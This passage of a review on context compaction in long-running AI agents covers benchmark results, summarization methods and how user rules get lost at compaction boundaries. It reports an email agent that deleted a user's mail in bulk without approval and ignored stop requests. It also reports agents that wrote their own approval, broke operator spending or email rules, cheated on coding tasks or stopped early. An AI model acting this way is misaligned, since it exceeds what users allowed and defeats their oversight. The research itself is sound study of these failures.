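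That 2% is a rough figure, because trouble in a run can cause compactions as well as result from them. The GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time rerunning the same tests and rereading files. When Salle and colleagues grouped all runs by number of compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight onward, while GPT-5.4's showed no decline even at sixteen or more.

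Early compaction did not raise scores either. If these models were much more error-prone with a context of 300,000 tokens than with one of 150,000, compacting at 160,000 should have helped. But the longest setting used only 38% of the million-token windows of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the results do not rule out a risk of failure that rises at longer context lengths. The earlier formulas also predict that the risk changes little around the best interval, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

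Frequent compaction may have added work without changing the score. The compaction counts imply that GPT-5.4 filled roughly 2.5 million tokens of context in a run when it compacted at 160,000 tokens (fifteen compactions), compared with about one million when it compacted at 380,000 (two compactions). The agent could have used the extra tokens to reread files and recover what it had lost, although both compaction counts have wide margins of error.

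### Five ways to shorten the history

At the 160,000-token setting, Salle and colleagues also compared four alternatives with the default, in which the agent summarizes its own history. The table gives the PaperBench scores that clearly changed.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also delete older tool outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
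| Also save the full history to a file | Little change | Little change | About 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning before summarizing | Little change | 0.43 | Little change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | Little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No alternative clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks. Saving the full history to a file and including its location in the summary kept everything recoverable but did not improve the scores. The agents may not have opened the file, or they may not have needed its contents. The effect of a smaller summarizer depended on the model that continued from its summaries, so an operator who changes the agent's model should retest the compaction method.

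These scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission. On ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, the researchers launched new runs until enough had succeeded and reported the failure rates separately. Failure rates were high, but no method consistently failed more often than the others. The scores alone are incomplete evidence of reliability, because an operator concerned with reliability would also count these failures.

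Salle and colleagues attribute the small effects partly to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. Compaction also removed rules that the agents were supposed to follow, and these scores do not measure that loss.

### A severe test of one compaction

A single compaction did far more damage in *CompAct-Bench*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 workspace tasks from an internal collection. For each task, they took one of the three runs and cut it after a quarter, half or three quarters of its actions. Twelve models each summarized the part before the cut. The agent that had solved the task then continued from each summary, with the original instructions and any files as they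 were at the cut.

On average, the agent completed the task 56.7% of the time. Its success rate ranged from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5.

The conditions were much harsher than in ordinary use. Each summary had to be about 10% as long as the history it replaced, and the models revised their drafts repeatedly to reach that length. This ratio is close to the one-eighth in Anthropic's sample session, but many of the histories were already short. In the software tasks compacted a quarter of the way through the run, the history averaged 2,300 tokens, too few to give an operator any reason to compact it, and the summary had to fit in about 230.

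The agent also had no spare actions. If the original run took twenty actions and the cut came after ten, the agent had to finish within ten more. Rereading a few files could make it fail. More than nine in ten failures happened because the agent ran out of actions.

The original runs did not face this limit, so comparing the results with their 100% success rate is misleading. If the number of actions needed to finish varies randomly between runs, a second continuation would take longer than the first about half the time, ties aside, even if the agent kept its full history. The drop from 100% to 56.7% therefore probably overstates the boundary loss by a wide margin. The gap of 22.5 points between the best and worst summarizers is better evidence, because all twelve worked on the same tasks under the same limit.

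### Early and late boundaries

The position of the cut had opposite effects on search and coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue without any history or summary. For the coding tasks, they did this twice, once with the files as the agent had left them and once with the original files restored.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
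| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Coding: summary and edited files | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding: edited files only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: original files only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

A search agent's record of which candidates it has excluded and which leads it still has to check exists only in its context. If the summary drops part of this record late in the run, the agent has few actions left to recover it.

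Search summaries raised success by 26 to 27 points at every position, so the later ones were not necessarily worse. The success rate without any history fell just as steeply, so the shrinking number of actions left may explain much of the decline. Chen and colleagues argue against this because, among tasks cut at the same position, those with a larger action allowance did not have a significantly higher success rate. But each comparison involved only 26 or 27 tasks, and none tested the much larger difference in allowance between an early cut and a late one.

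In coding tasks, agents had saved more of their progress to disk by the time of a late cut. They had already edited a file in 30% of the tasks cut at a quarter of the run, compared with 88% of those cut at three quarters. Across all cut positions, success averaged 86.9% when an edit came before the cut and 53.0% when none did. Among runs with an edit, having also run tests before the cut made no difference. The edits themselves mattered, though tasks that reach an edit early may also be easier. At the latest cut, restoring the original files lowered success from 71.9% to 15.6% for agents given no history.

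In coding tasks, when the context was cut at the earliest point, agents that restarted with only the task and the files did as well as those that continued from a summary. At later cuts, a summary raised task success by about 14 points. The safest time to reset a coding agent is therefore probably just after it has saved a substantial piece of work, with a note about what remains. A search agent could get some of the same protection by writing its findings to a file as it goes.

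### Repeated work and premature conclusions

GPT-5.6 Sol listed the facts, decisions and open questions that the agent would need after the cut, an average of about 28 per task. It then checked every summary against the list for its task. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Chen and colleagues reviewed some of these judgments by hand.

Omissions often led to repeated work. In 54.8% of the failed continuations to which this applied, the agent repeated something it had already completed. Such repetition was 18 percentage points more common when the summary had left out an important fact. The agent nearly always tried to reconstruct lost information, but when it had no spare actions, the attempt could use up its action allowance.

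Distorted summaries could instead make the agent stop too soon. One question asked about a school with a Latin name that was formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits the merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent kept looking and found the right school 31 actions later. One summary presented this weak candidate under the heading "Answer Identified", and the next agent submitted it as the answer after two actions, which was wrong.

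Some summaries that recorded the doubt also led to a wrong answer. The agent rejected Emmanuel College but then chose another school that matched only some of the clues. Failures before the agent ran out of actions were rare overall. In 57% of them, the summary stated an unresolved guess as settled, compared with 46% of the failures from running out of actions. Chen and colleagues report these rates only for failed continuations, so the rates do not show how much each kind of error raises the chance of failure.

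An agent can also do better with a summary than with the full history. In one search task, the agent had not settled on an answer after 145 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol condensed about 700,000 characters of history and identified a search result that the agent had seen but never opened. The next agent checked it and answered correctly in three actions, whereas the original run had needed 49 more. The boundary loss p counts only the runs that a break ruins, so the net effect of a break can be better than −p.

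### Discarding the history

If summaries can carry false conclusions forward, discarding the history may sometimes be better. Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, tested this with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 700 search questions, running each question three times. Whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens, the software shortened it, keeping the most recent turns and handling the older ones in one of several ways.

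| Treatment of the older history | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 69.0% |
| Delete old tool results | 72.6% |
| Replace with a summary | 73.1% |
| Discard | 73.7% |
| Convert to images of the text | 74.2% |

Discarding produced about 13 more correct answers than summarizing out of 2,100, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both methods did better than keeping everything, mostly because of one set of 200 English-language questions, where discarding scored 71.3% and keeping everything scored 59.8%. On two of the other three sets, discarding and keeping everything scored within a point of each other.

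Su and colleagues suggest that each discard gives the agent a new attempt at the question, free of misleading history. Let q_j be the probability that attempt j fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within K attempts is then

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K.

Yang's model of contaminated retries is the special case in which all q_j after the first are equal. The formula holds for any sequence of attempts, whatever the software does with the history. Under the formula, discarding the history helps only if it lowers the later q_j, which Su and colleagues did not measure. They call the explanation plausible rather than demonstrated. Discarding could also raise the later q_j, because an agent that has to combine findings from several attempts would lose the earlier ones.

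When the history contained images, however, discards and text summaries lowered accuracy. On two sets of questions about pictures, the agent answered 27.3% and 23.3% correctly with its full history, 24.7% and 21.8% after discards, and 24.0% and 21.0% with text summaries, which cannot preserve everything the agent may later need to see in a picture. Keeping the original images and converting the surrounding text to images raised accuracy to 31.7% and 28.5%.

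Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that deleting everything was worse than summarizing. They gave three open-weight models 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. The first four policies below shortened the context, if at all, when it reached 30% of its maximum size. The figures are average accuracies.

| Policy | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
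|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete everything | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarize | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarize when the model judges it useful | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the policy Su and colleagues call discarding keeps the most recent turns and so corresponds to the third policy here rather than the second. In both experiments, keeping the recent turns worked about as well as writing a summary. For search tasks of this kind, the agent's last few steps may contain most of what it needs to continue.

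### Letting the agent choose the moment

The last policy in the table is SelfCompact, which Li and colleagues designed to avoid cutting an agent off in the middle of something. At regular intervals, the software gives the model a short checklist and asks whether to compress or continue. The checklist favors compressing when the agent has finished a subtask or is converging on an answer, and continuing when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. The model must support its decision with quotations from its own work. If it decides to continue, the software removes the question about compressing from the context. If it decides to compress, the same model writes a summary and continues from the summary and the original question.

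SelfCompact scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than summarizing at a fixed threshold. For GLM-4.7-Flash, Li and colleagues also let the model choose when to summarize without the checklist. Accuracy was 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. These models could apply stated criteria for when to compact, but did not reliably recognize a good moment without them. Li and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which may need less guidance.

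The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because SelfCompact usually compacted before the context reached the 30% threshold, which gave its agents shorter contexts as well as better-timed compaction. Comparing it with a fixed schedule that has the same average interval would separate the two effects. SelfCompact also cost slightly more than the fixed threshold for two of the three models ($0.07 and $0.08 per question instead of $0.05 and $0.06), but about half as much as running those models without compaction.

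The comparison on competition mathematics was fairer because Li and colleagues gave both methods similar numbers of tokens. SelfCompact did better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. They also tracked how one small model's answers changed from one summary to the next when it summarized every 16,000 tokens. The answer went from wrong to correct 1,486 times and from correct to wrong 1,009 times. An ideal policy that skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real system could follow this policy, since it would have to know the right answer, but the difference shows how much harm the fixed schedule did alongside its benefits. SelfCompact reached 45.5%.

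The rule about being stuck is open to question. According to the retry argument, an agent stuck because of misleading history should gain the most from a fresh attempt. But a summary written at that moment might pass on the same history. Li and colleagues removed the checklist only as a whole, so their results do not show whether this rule helps.

### Training models to work across boundaries

A model can also learn to write better summaries and make better use of them. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) taught both skills with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Each attempt could include up to three compactions, and after each one the model continued with its summary and normally the last two steps. Both summaries and actions were rewarded when the task succeeded, so the researchers did not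 have to define a good summary in advance.

Compaction divides an attempt into segments, which complicates training. If every segment counted equally, attempts with many compactions would have too much influence, so the method weights each token equally. It also reduces the credit for early segments by multiplying each segment's credit by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens generated after the segment and γλ is slightly below 1. Without this factor, an early summary would receive credit as if success had come immediately after it.

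The table compares two models on repairs from SWE-bench Verified and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the scores are with compaction switched on.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, repairs | GLM-4.7-Flash, command line | GLM-4.5-Air, repairs | GLM-4.5-Air, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
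| With compaction, but no reward for summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL added 5.5 and 6.7 points for the smaller model and 6.6 and 4.9 points for the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably prepare a model to work across context boundaries. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score on repairs to 52.5% in a single context, but the score fell to 48.2% with compaction on.

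Rewarding the summaries made them longer and more detailed during training. Without that reward, they became shorter. The larger model also needed fewer compactions and tool calls after CompactionRL, probably because it had to rediscover less information.

A separate test changed only the summarizer. GLM-4.7-Flash did the repair tasks, with about one compaction per task. It solved 50.5% of them with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 200 tasks, chance could account for much of the five-point gain. If the gain is real, the better summaries helped about one more run in twenty succeed. Some of these successes may have come from ideas that the stronger model added, rather than from information that GLM-4.7-Flash would have lost.

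### More room or a cleaner context

Compaction also lets an agent work for longer, so many of these gains do not show that clearing the context makes it more reliable. In the search experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, an agent without compaction had to stop when its window was full. In their mathematics tests, the smallest Qwen3 model used 16,000 tokens without compaction and 44,000 with fixed summaries. An agent that can use more tokens will solve more problems even if the risk per step stays the same.

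Li, Hou and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. Before CompactionRL training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of repairs with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions, and 59.5% in a single window of 160,000 tokens. Compaction gave the model no visible advantage over keeping everything, although it allowed up to twice as much text in total. After the training, the model solved 66.4% with compaction but only 61.8% in the long window, so it had learned to work from summaries rather than become better at the tasks in general.

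The limit on actions also helps explain why losses were heavy in CompAct-Bench while scores stayed nearly constant in the experiment by Salle and colleagues. The agents in that experiment had most of their work on disk and had hours to reread files and recover what a summary left out. In CompAct-Bench, the same recovery used up actions that the agent needed to finish the task, and the search tasks had no files to consult. Mittal's finding that agents with a shortened history declined faster fits this pattern. The boundary loss p therefore depends on the task and the time available as well as on the summary.

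SelfCompact did better than the fixed threshold while compacting earlier, when the agent still had plenty of room. This is the best sign that clearing the context itself helps. The advantage was largest, at 5 to 20 points, on the hardest two fifths of questions in one search benchmark, where agents without compaction generated the most text. A hazard that rises with context length would produce this pattern, but so could well-chosen stopping points.

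## Experiments: which instructions are lost at each boundary

After a compaction, an agent can do its task well and score well on a benchmark while breaking a rule that the summary left out.

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, described losing control of her inbox. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email and other errands, to suggest which messages to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction at that point, and it then deleted emails in bulk. She told it three times to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed,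 2026) reports that she later called relying on the small test a "rookie mistake".

The evidence for the cause comes from Yue herself. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also says that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and did not know whether she had missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her. A lost instruction would not explain why the agent continued after three messages telling it to stop.

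### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same request, including the rule not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

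| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions come from 20 original runs, each continued five times with differently worded prompts. The zero in the first row therefore means no deletions in 20 separate runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment also didn't run any agents past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so part of the increase could come from the longer run.

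The effect of the rule itself is clearer. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 that had kept it (8%). Restating the rule, with the same summaries and mailboxes, more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. It did not prevent them all, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task. One summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. After receiving the rule again, one agent wrote its own statement of approval, and another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

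### Why the task survives and the rule does not

*KVMem* (2026) notes that a user's constraint may look unimportant during compaction and become critical later. The task is hard to overlook because nearly every tool call and file in the history relates to it, but a prohibition that the agent has obeyed leaves hardly any trace, since the history records only what the agent did. After compaction, the agent can still reread its files, but not a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

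Some summarization prompts add to the problem by not asking what the user wants preserved. Of the 29 prompts that Min and Chen (2026) collected from widely used agent software in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, eighteen ask for the user's goals or constraints, two ask in a weaker form, and nine do not ask. Asking helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint, the share that survived in long chats rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

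### How often a rule survives one compaction

To measure losses more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They put them one at a time in the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long. Another model then judged whether each rule was still present after compaction.

| Compaction method | Agents using tools | Web research | Chat |
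|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
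| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These figures average 17%, which describes none of the methods well. The first method deletes the opening message unless the history is very short, so it could hardly have scored above zero. On histories of about 220,000 tokens, the open-weight summarizers averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. In research runs, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule with OpenClaw's prompt but only a quarter with the Anthropic prompt, possibly because only OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints.

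The chat figures are the weakest evidence. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated a rule from the first conversation as out of date. The summaries were also extremely short. On average, the history was 182 times as long as the text that replaced it, compared with about eight times in Anthropic's sample session.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written into real software issues, using the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked. Repetition by users can also help a rule survive, though most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions. Labeling a planted rule as an important constraint raised its survival from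 9% to 22% with gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt.

Rules survived more often when the history was shorter or when the user had stated them recently. The next figures are for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, on histories of tool-using agents.

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
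| Latest message | 81% | 80% |

With histories of 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%, but compacting early also creates more boundaries. If a rule from the first message had the same chance at every boundary, it would survive two compactions at 50,000 tokens (0.59²) or ten at 10,000 tokens (0.90¹⁰) about 35% of the time. A single compaction at 100,000 tokens gives 36%. On these figures, compacting more often would make almost no difference to whether the rule survives. This assumes the retention rate stays constant from one boundary to the next, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

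### Loss over repeated compactions

Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through the program-rebuilding tasks from the previous section: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The rules appeared only in the opening message, so they survived a compaction only if the summary restated them. The summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

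Let R_k be the share of the rules present in the kth summary. The average retention per boundary between summaries i and j is then

(R_j / R_i)^(1/(j − i)).

Between the first and tenth summaries, for example, this is (0.357/0.693)^(1/9), or 93%.

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of three | Share of rules present | Retention per boundary since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
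| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 93% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 89% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 97% |

More rules disappeared at the first boundary than at any later one. If every boundary had kept 69% of the rules that reached it, fewer than 3% of the original rules would have remained in the tenth summary, but 36% did. Later losses were perhaps smaller because a rule that gets into one short summary is easy to copy into the next.

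The averages also pool models that left out very different numbers of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 also compacted less often, so the later rows come mostly from the GPT models. If each model always left out its own average number of rules and contributed the same number of runs, the pooled average would start at 1.67 and rise to 2.73 once only GPT-5.3-Codex runs remained, even though no model had become worse. The actual starting value of 0.92 is much lower than 1.67, so some of the increase is probably real. The last row is especially uncertain because few runs lasted beyond the 28th compaction.

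*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) also found uneven retention in a test of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model audited a large code base through 138 compactions, and after each one the software put the same ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code, back into the context. The first three summaries contained none of the facts, 53 of the next 63 contained all ten, and the last 72 contained none. No summary contained only some of them. Saha could not fully explain the changes, and the test was a single run that used facts rather than rules. But it suggests that a summarizer may keep or drop a block of information as a whole. If so, the losses of separate rules would not be independent.

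*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that repeated irreversible summaries will make task errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. The rule counts show the opposite pattern, since almost half of the loss over ten compactions occurred at the first. However, the prediction is about task errors rather than missing rules, and at most three rules can go missing.

Losing a rule did not necessarily lead the agent to break it. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules could not have started it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

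### Which instructions users lose in practice

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that were still in force at a compaction, then judged whether the next summary conveyed each one. It found that the summaries preserved 81% of them, while a judge from a different model family found about 75%.

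| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost at one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a given condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Do not touch a given file | 36.8% |

These sessions lost far fewer constraints than the tests with planted rules, probably in part because those tests put the rules at the very start of a long history and used very short summaries. But Wang and colleagues also found that instructions about the process survived least often.

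A feature requirement is relatively safe even if the summary omits it, because the agent may already have saved the feature's code to disk. An instruction to pause for review leaves no such record, so the agent from the first section might forget the operator's rule about the payments module but remember exactly which payment feature it was building. If a process instruction had a constant 64% chance of surviving each boundary, it would survive three boundaries about a quarter of the time. The results from repeated compactions show why this estimate is only rough.

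### From a lost rule to a violation

Let k be the probability that a rule survives the boundary, and let v_kept and v_lost be the chances that the agent later breaks it with and without the rule in its context. The overall chance of a violation is

k × v_kept + (1 − k) × v_lost.

In the inbox experiment, the violation rate after a boundary is 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 37%, or 30%. If the operator counts a violation as a failure, the boundary loss p is this rate minus the rate with no boundary. An agent that would have behaved acceptably without the rule has a low v_lost, so losing the same rule can be harmless in one job and disastrous in another.

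*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured violations directly, using seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the agent received a request that it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. With the rule in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% for agents that had never received the rule. Five models broke rules in 19% to 59% of their runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 4%, and GLM-5.1 never did.

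GLM-5.1 did well largely because of the summaries it wrote. Chen had three models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 runs per combination. The table gives the violation rates.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4 as the agent | GLM-5.1 as the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

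Violations depend on both the summarizer and the agent, although Chen concludes that the agent does not matter. In the first row, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same summarizer. Switching to GLM-5.1's summaries reduced violations for every agent. In a separate test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it.

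Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only six for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow general safety rules without being told to, so v_lost is low for those rules. A test that uses only general safety rules would therefore underestimate how often compaction leads models to violate an operator's own rules.

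Chen deliberately set tight word limits for the summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compacting repeatedly was worse than compacting once, with violations rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Putting the rules back

To fix this, Chen stored the rules separately and inserted them unchanged after every boundary, and violations returned to 0% for all seven models. The inserted rule took up about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so the reminder did not make them refuse legitimate work. Reinsertion was unnecessary for rules in a system message that the software preserved, because compaction did not increase violations of those rules.

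This requires identifying the rules, for which Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reads each user message as it arrives. If the message contains an instruction meant to last, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the software appends to every later summary. The list retained 93.7% of the planted rules in tool-use histories, 95.1% in research histories and 90.3% in chats. Finding a rule in a single message is easier than finding it in 100,000 tokens of history.

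That success rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, because each test rule began with "For the rest of this session" and the small model was told to discard any instruction not clearly meant to last. The measure also checks only whether the planted rule is on the list, so a list full of temporary requests would not lower the score.

Re-inserting a rule can work better than never compacting. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. The table shows how often it chose correctly. Where there was a summary, it was generated with OpenClaw's prompt.

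| What the model had | Agents using tools | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Full history, with the rule in the first message | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Summary | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| Summary followed by the rule | 98% | 96% | 95% |

The model often ignored a rule that was still in its context but 100,000 tokens back, so much of the problem existed before any compaction. Restating the rules at a boundary could therefore lower the risk of a violation. The benefit comes from the reminder, and an operator could get at least some of it by repeating the rules without compacting. In the test, the restated rule also came immediately before the question, and its influence might fade as the context filled again.

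The software has to insert stored information automatically. In one of Saha's tests, an agent had a store of relevant notes and guidance on using it, but never opened it in 114 turns. In the long audit, automatic insertion delivered all ten facts after each of the 138 compactions. But the assignment was not in the store, and the agent's idea of it drifted until the agent was looking for a "Phase 52" in a job with sixteen phases.

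### What re-insertion cannot fix

An agent may break a rule it has just read. Chen's 0% result comes from short tests in which the agent took a single action. In the inbox experiment, agents kept working for many steps after the reminder, and 13% of sessions still had deletions. In Saha's run without a memory store, the instructions for every phase repeated a ban on shell commands, but the agent ran 260 shell commands.

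A summary can also contradict an instruction that remains in the context. In Min and Chen's experiment, the user's request always stayed in the context. They traced 35 failed runs on tasks in simulated everyday apps, and in 15 of them the agent followed a summary entry that had changed the meaning of the request. One user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. The 35 failures came from only ten kinds of task, so the proportion may differ on other tasks. Deleting summary entries that no tool output or earlier summary supported raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it sometimes removed a useful note.

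Any list that only adds rules will have trouble when a rule changes. Suppose Yue had replied, "Go ahead and delete the newsletters." The small model that collects lasting rules would probably skip this message because it concerns only the current task. If the summary also omitted the permission, the agent would have only the old ban in its context and might refuse to do what its user had approved. A safe store would have to record when each rule was given, what it covers and what ended it, which requires the same kind of judgment that summarizers often get wrong.

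Two stored rules can also conflict. Wang and colleagues' 15 rules include one against asking for confirmation before making changes and another that requires it. They tested each rule separately, so their results do not show what an agent would do with both. Copying the rules word for word preserves the conflict, but a list without dates loses the order of the messages, which might have shown which rule replaced the other.

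Finally, a rule that the user never stated can't be copied, so Chen excludes implicit rules. An operator who rejects three large code changes in a row and accepts several small ones has shown a fairly clear preference without stating it. If the summary leaves out the rejections, the agent may propose a fourth large change in the next session, even if the summary keeps every explicit rule.

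## Reports from agents run for many hours

Few of the experiments described so far resemble an agent working for days on one project. People who build such agents have described longer runs, but almost never with a comparison group. They often changed the model, prompts and reset policy together, and they had more reason to write about runs that went well. Their accounts can show that a problem occurs, but seldom how often or whether a reset fixed it.

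### Anthropic's resets, and why it dropped them

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways its agents failed on software projects too large for one context window. Some agents tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The agent in the next session found unfinished code with no explanation, had to guess what had happened, and spent substantial time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session sometimes saw how much already existed and declared the job done.

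Both failures happened because a new session had too little information about the old one, so both are examples of boundary loss. Anthropic's remedy was the checklist of features mentioned earlier. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent listed over 200 features in the first session and marked every one as failing. In each later session, it made incremental progress and had to leave the code in a clean state.

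In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction alone did not solve the problem, so resets became essential. Because the risk of stopping early rises near the end of the window, a reset well before that point should avoid most of it. The problem resembles the clock error in the Patriot battery, except that it may disappear with the next model.

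Anthropic reports in *Scaling Managed Agents* that when it ran the same control program with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early and the resets had become "dead weight". It then ran agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent that wrote a music production program worked coherently for over two hours, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

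Anthropic published no rates of early stopping for any of these models, and its accounts differ. In March it wrote that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, but in later accounts it said the behavior was gone. Two Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), said in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that Opus 4.5 itself had context anxiety, which disappeared with Opus 4.6. The system without resets also had two new agents, one that planned the application and one that tested it, which could have made up for some of the benefit lost by removing resets.

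Early stopping was only one of Anthropic's two reasons for resets. The other was that models lose coherence as the context fills, and *Best practices*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, still warns that performance degrades as this happens. Models may also stop early for reasons other than the context limit. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take more shortcuts than GPT-5.2, but it doesn't connect this to the context limit.

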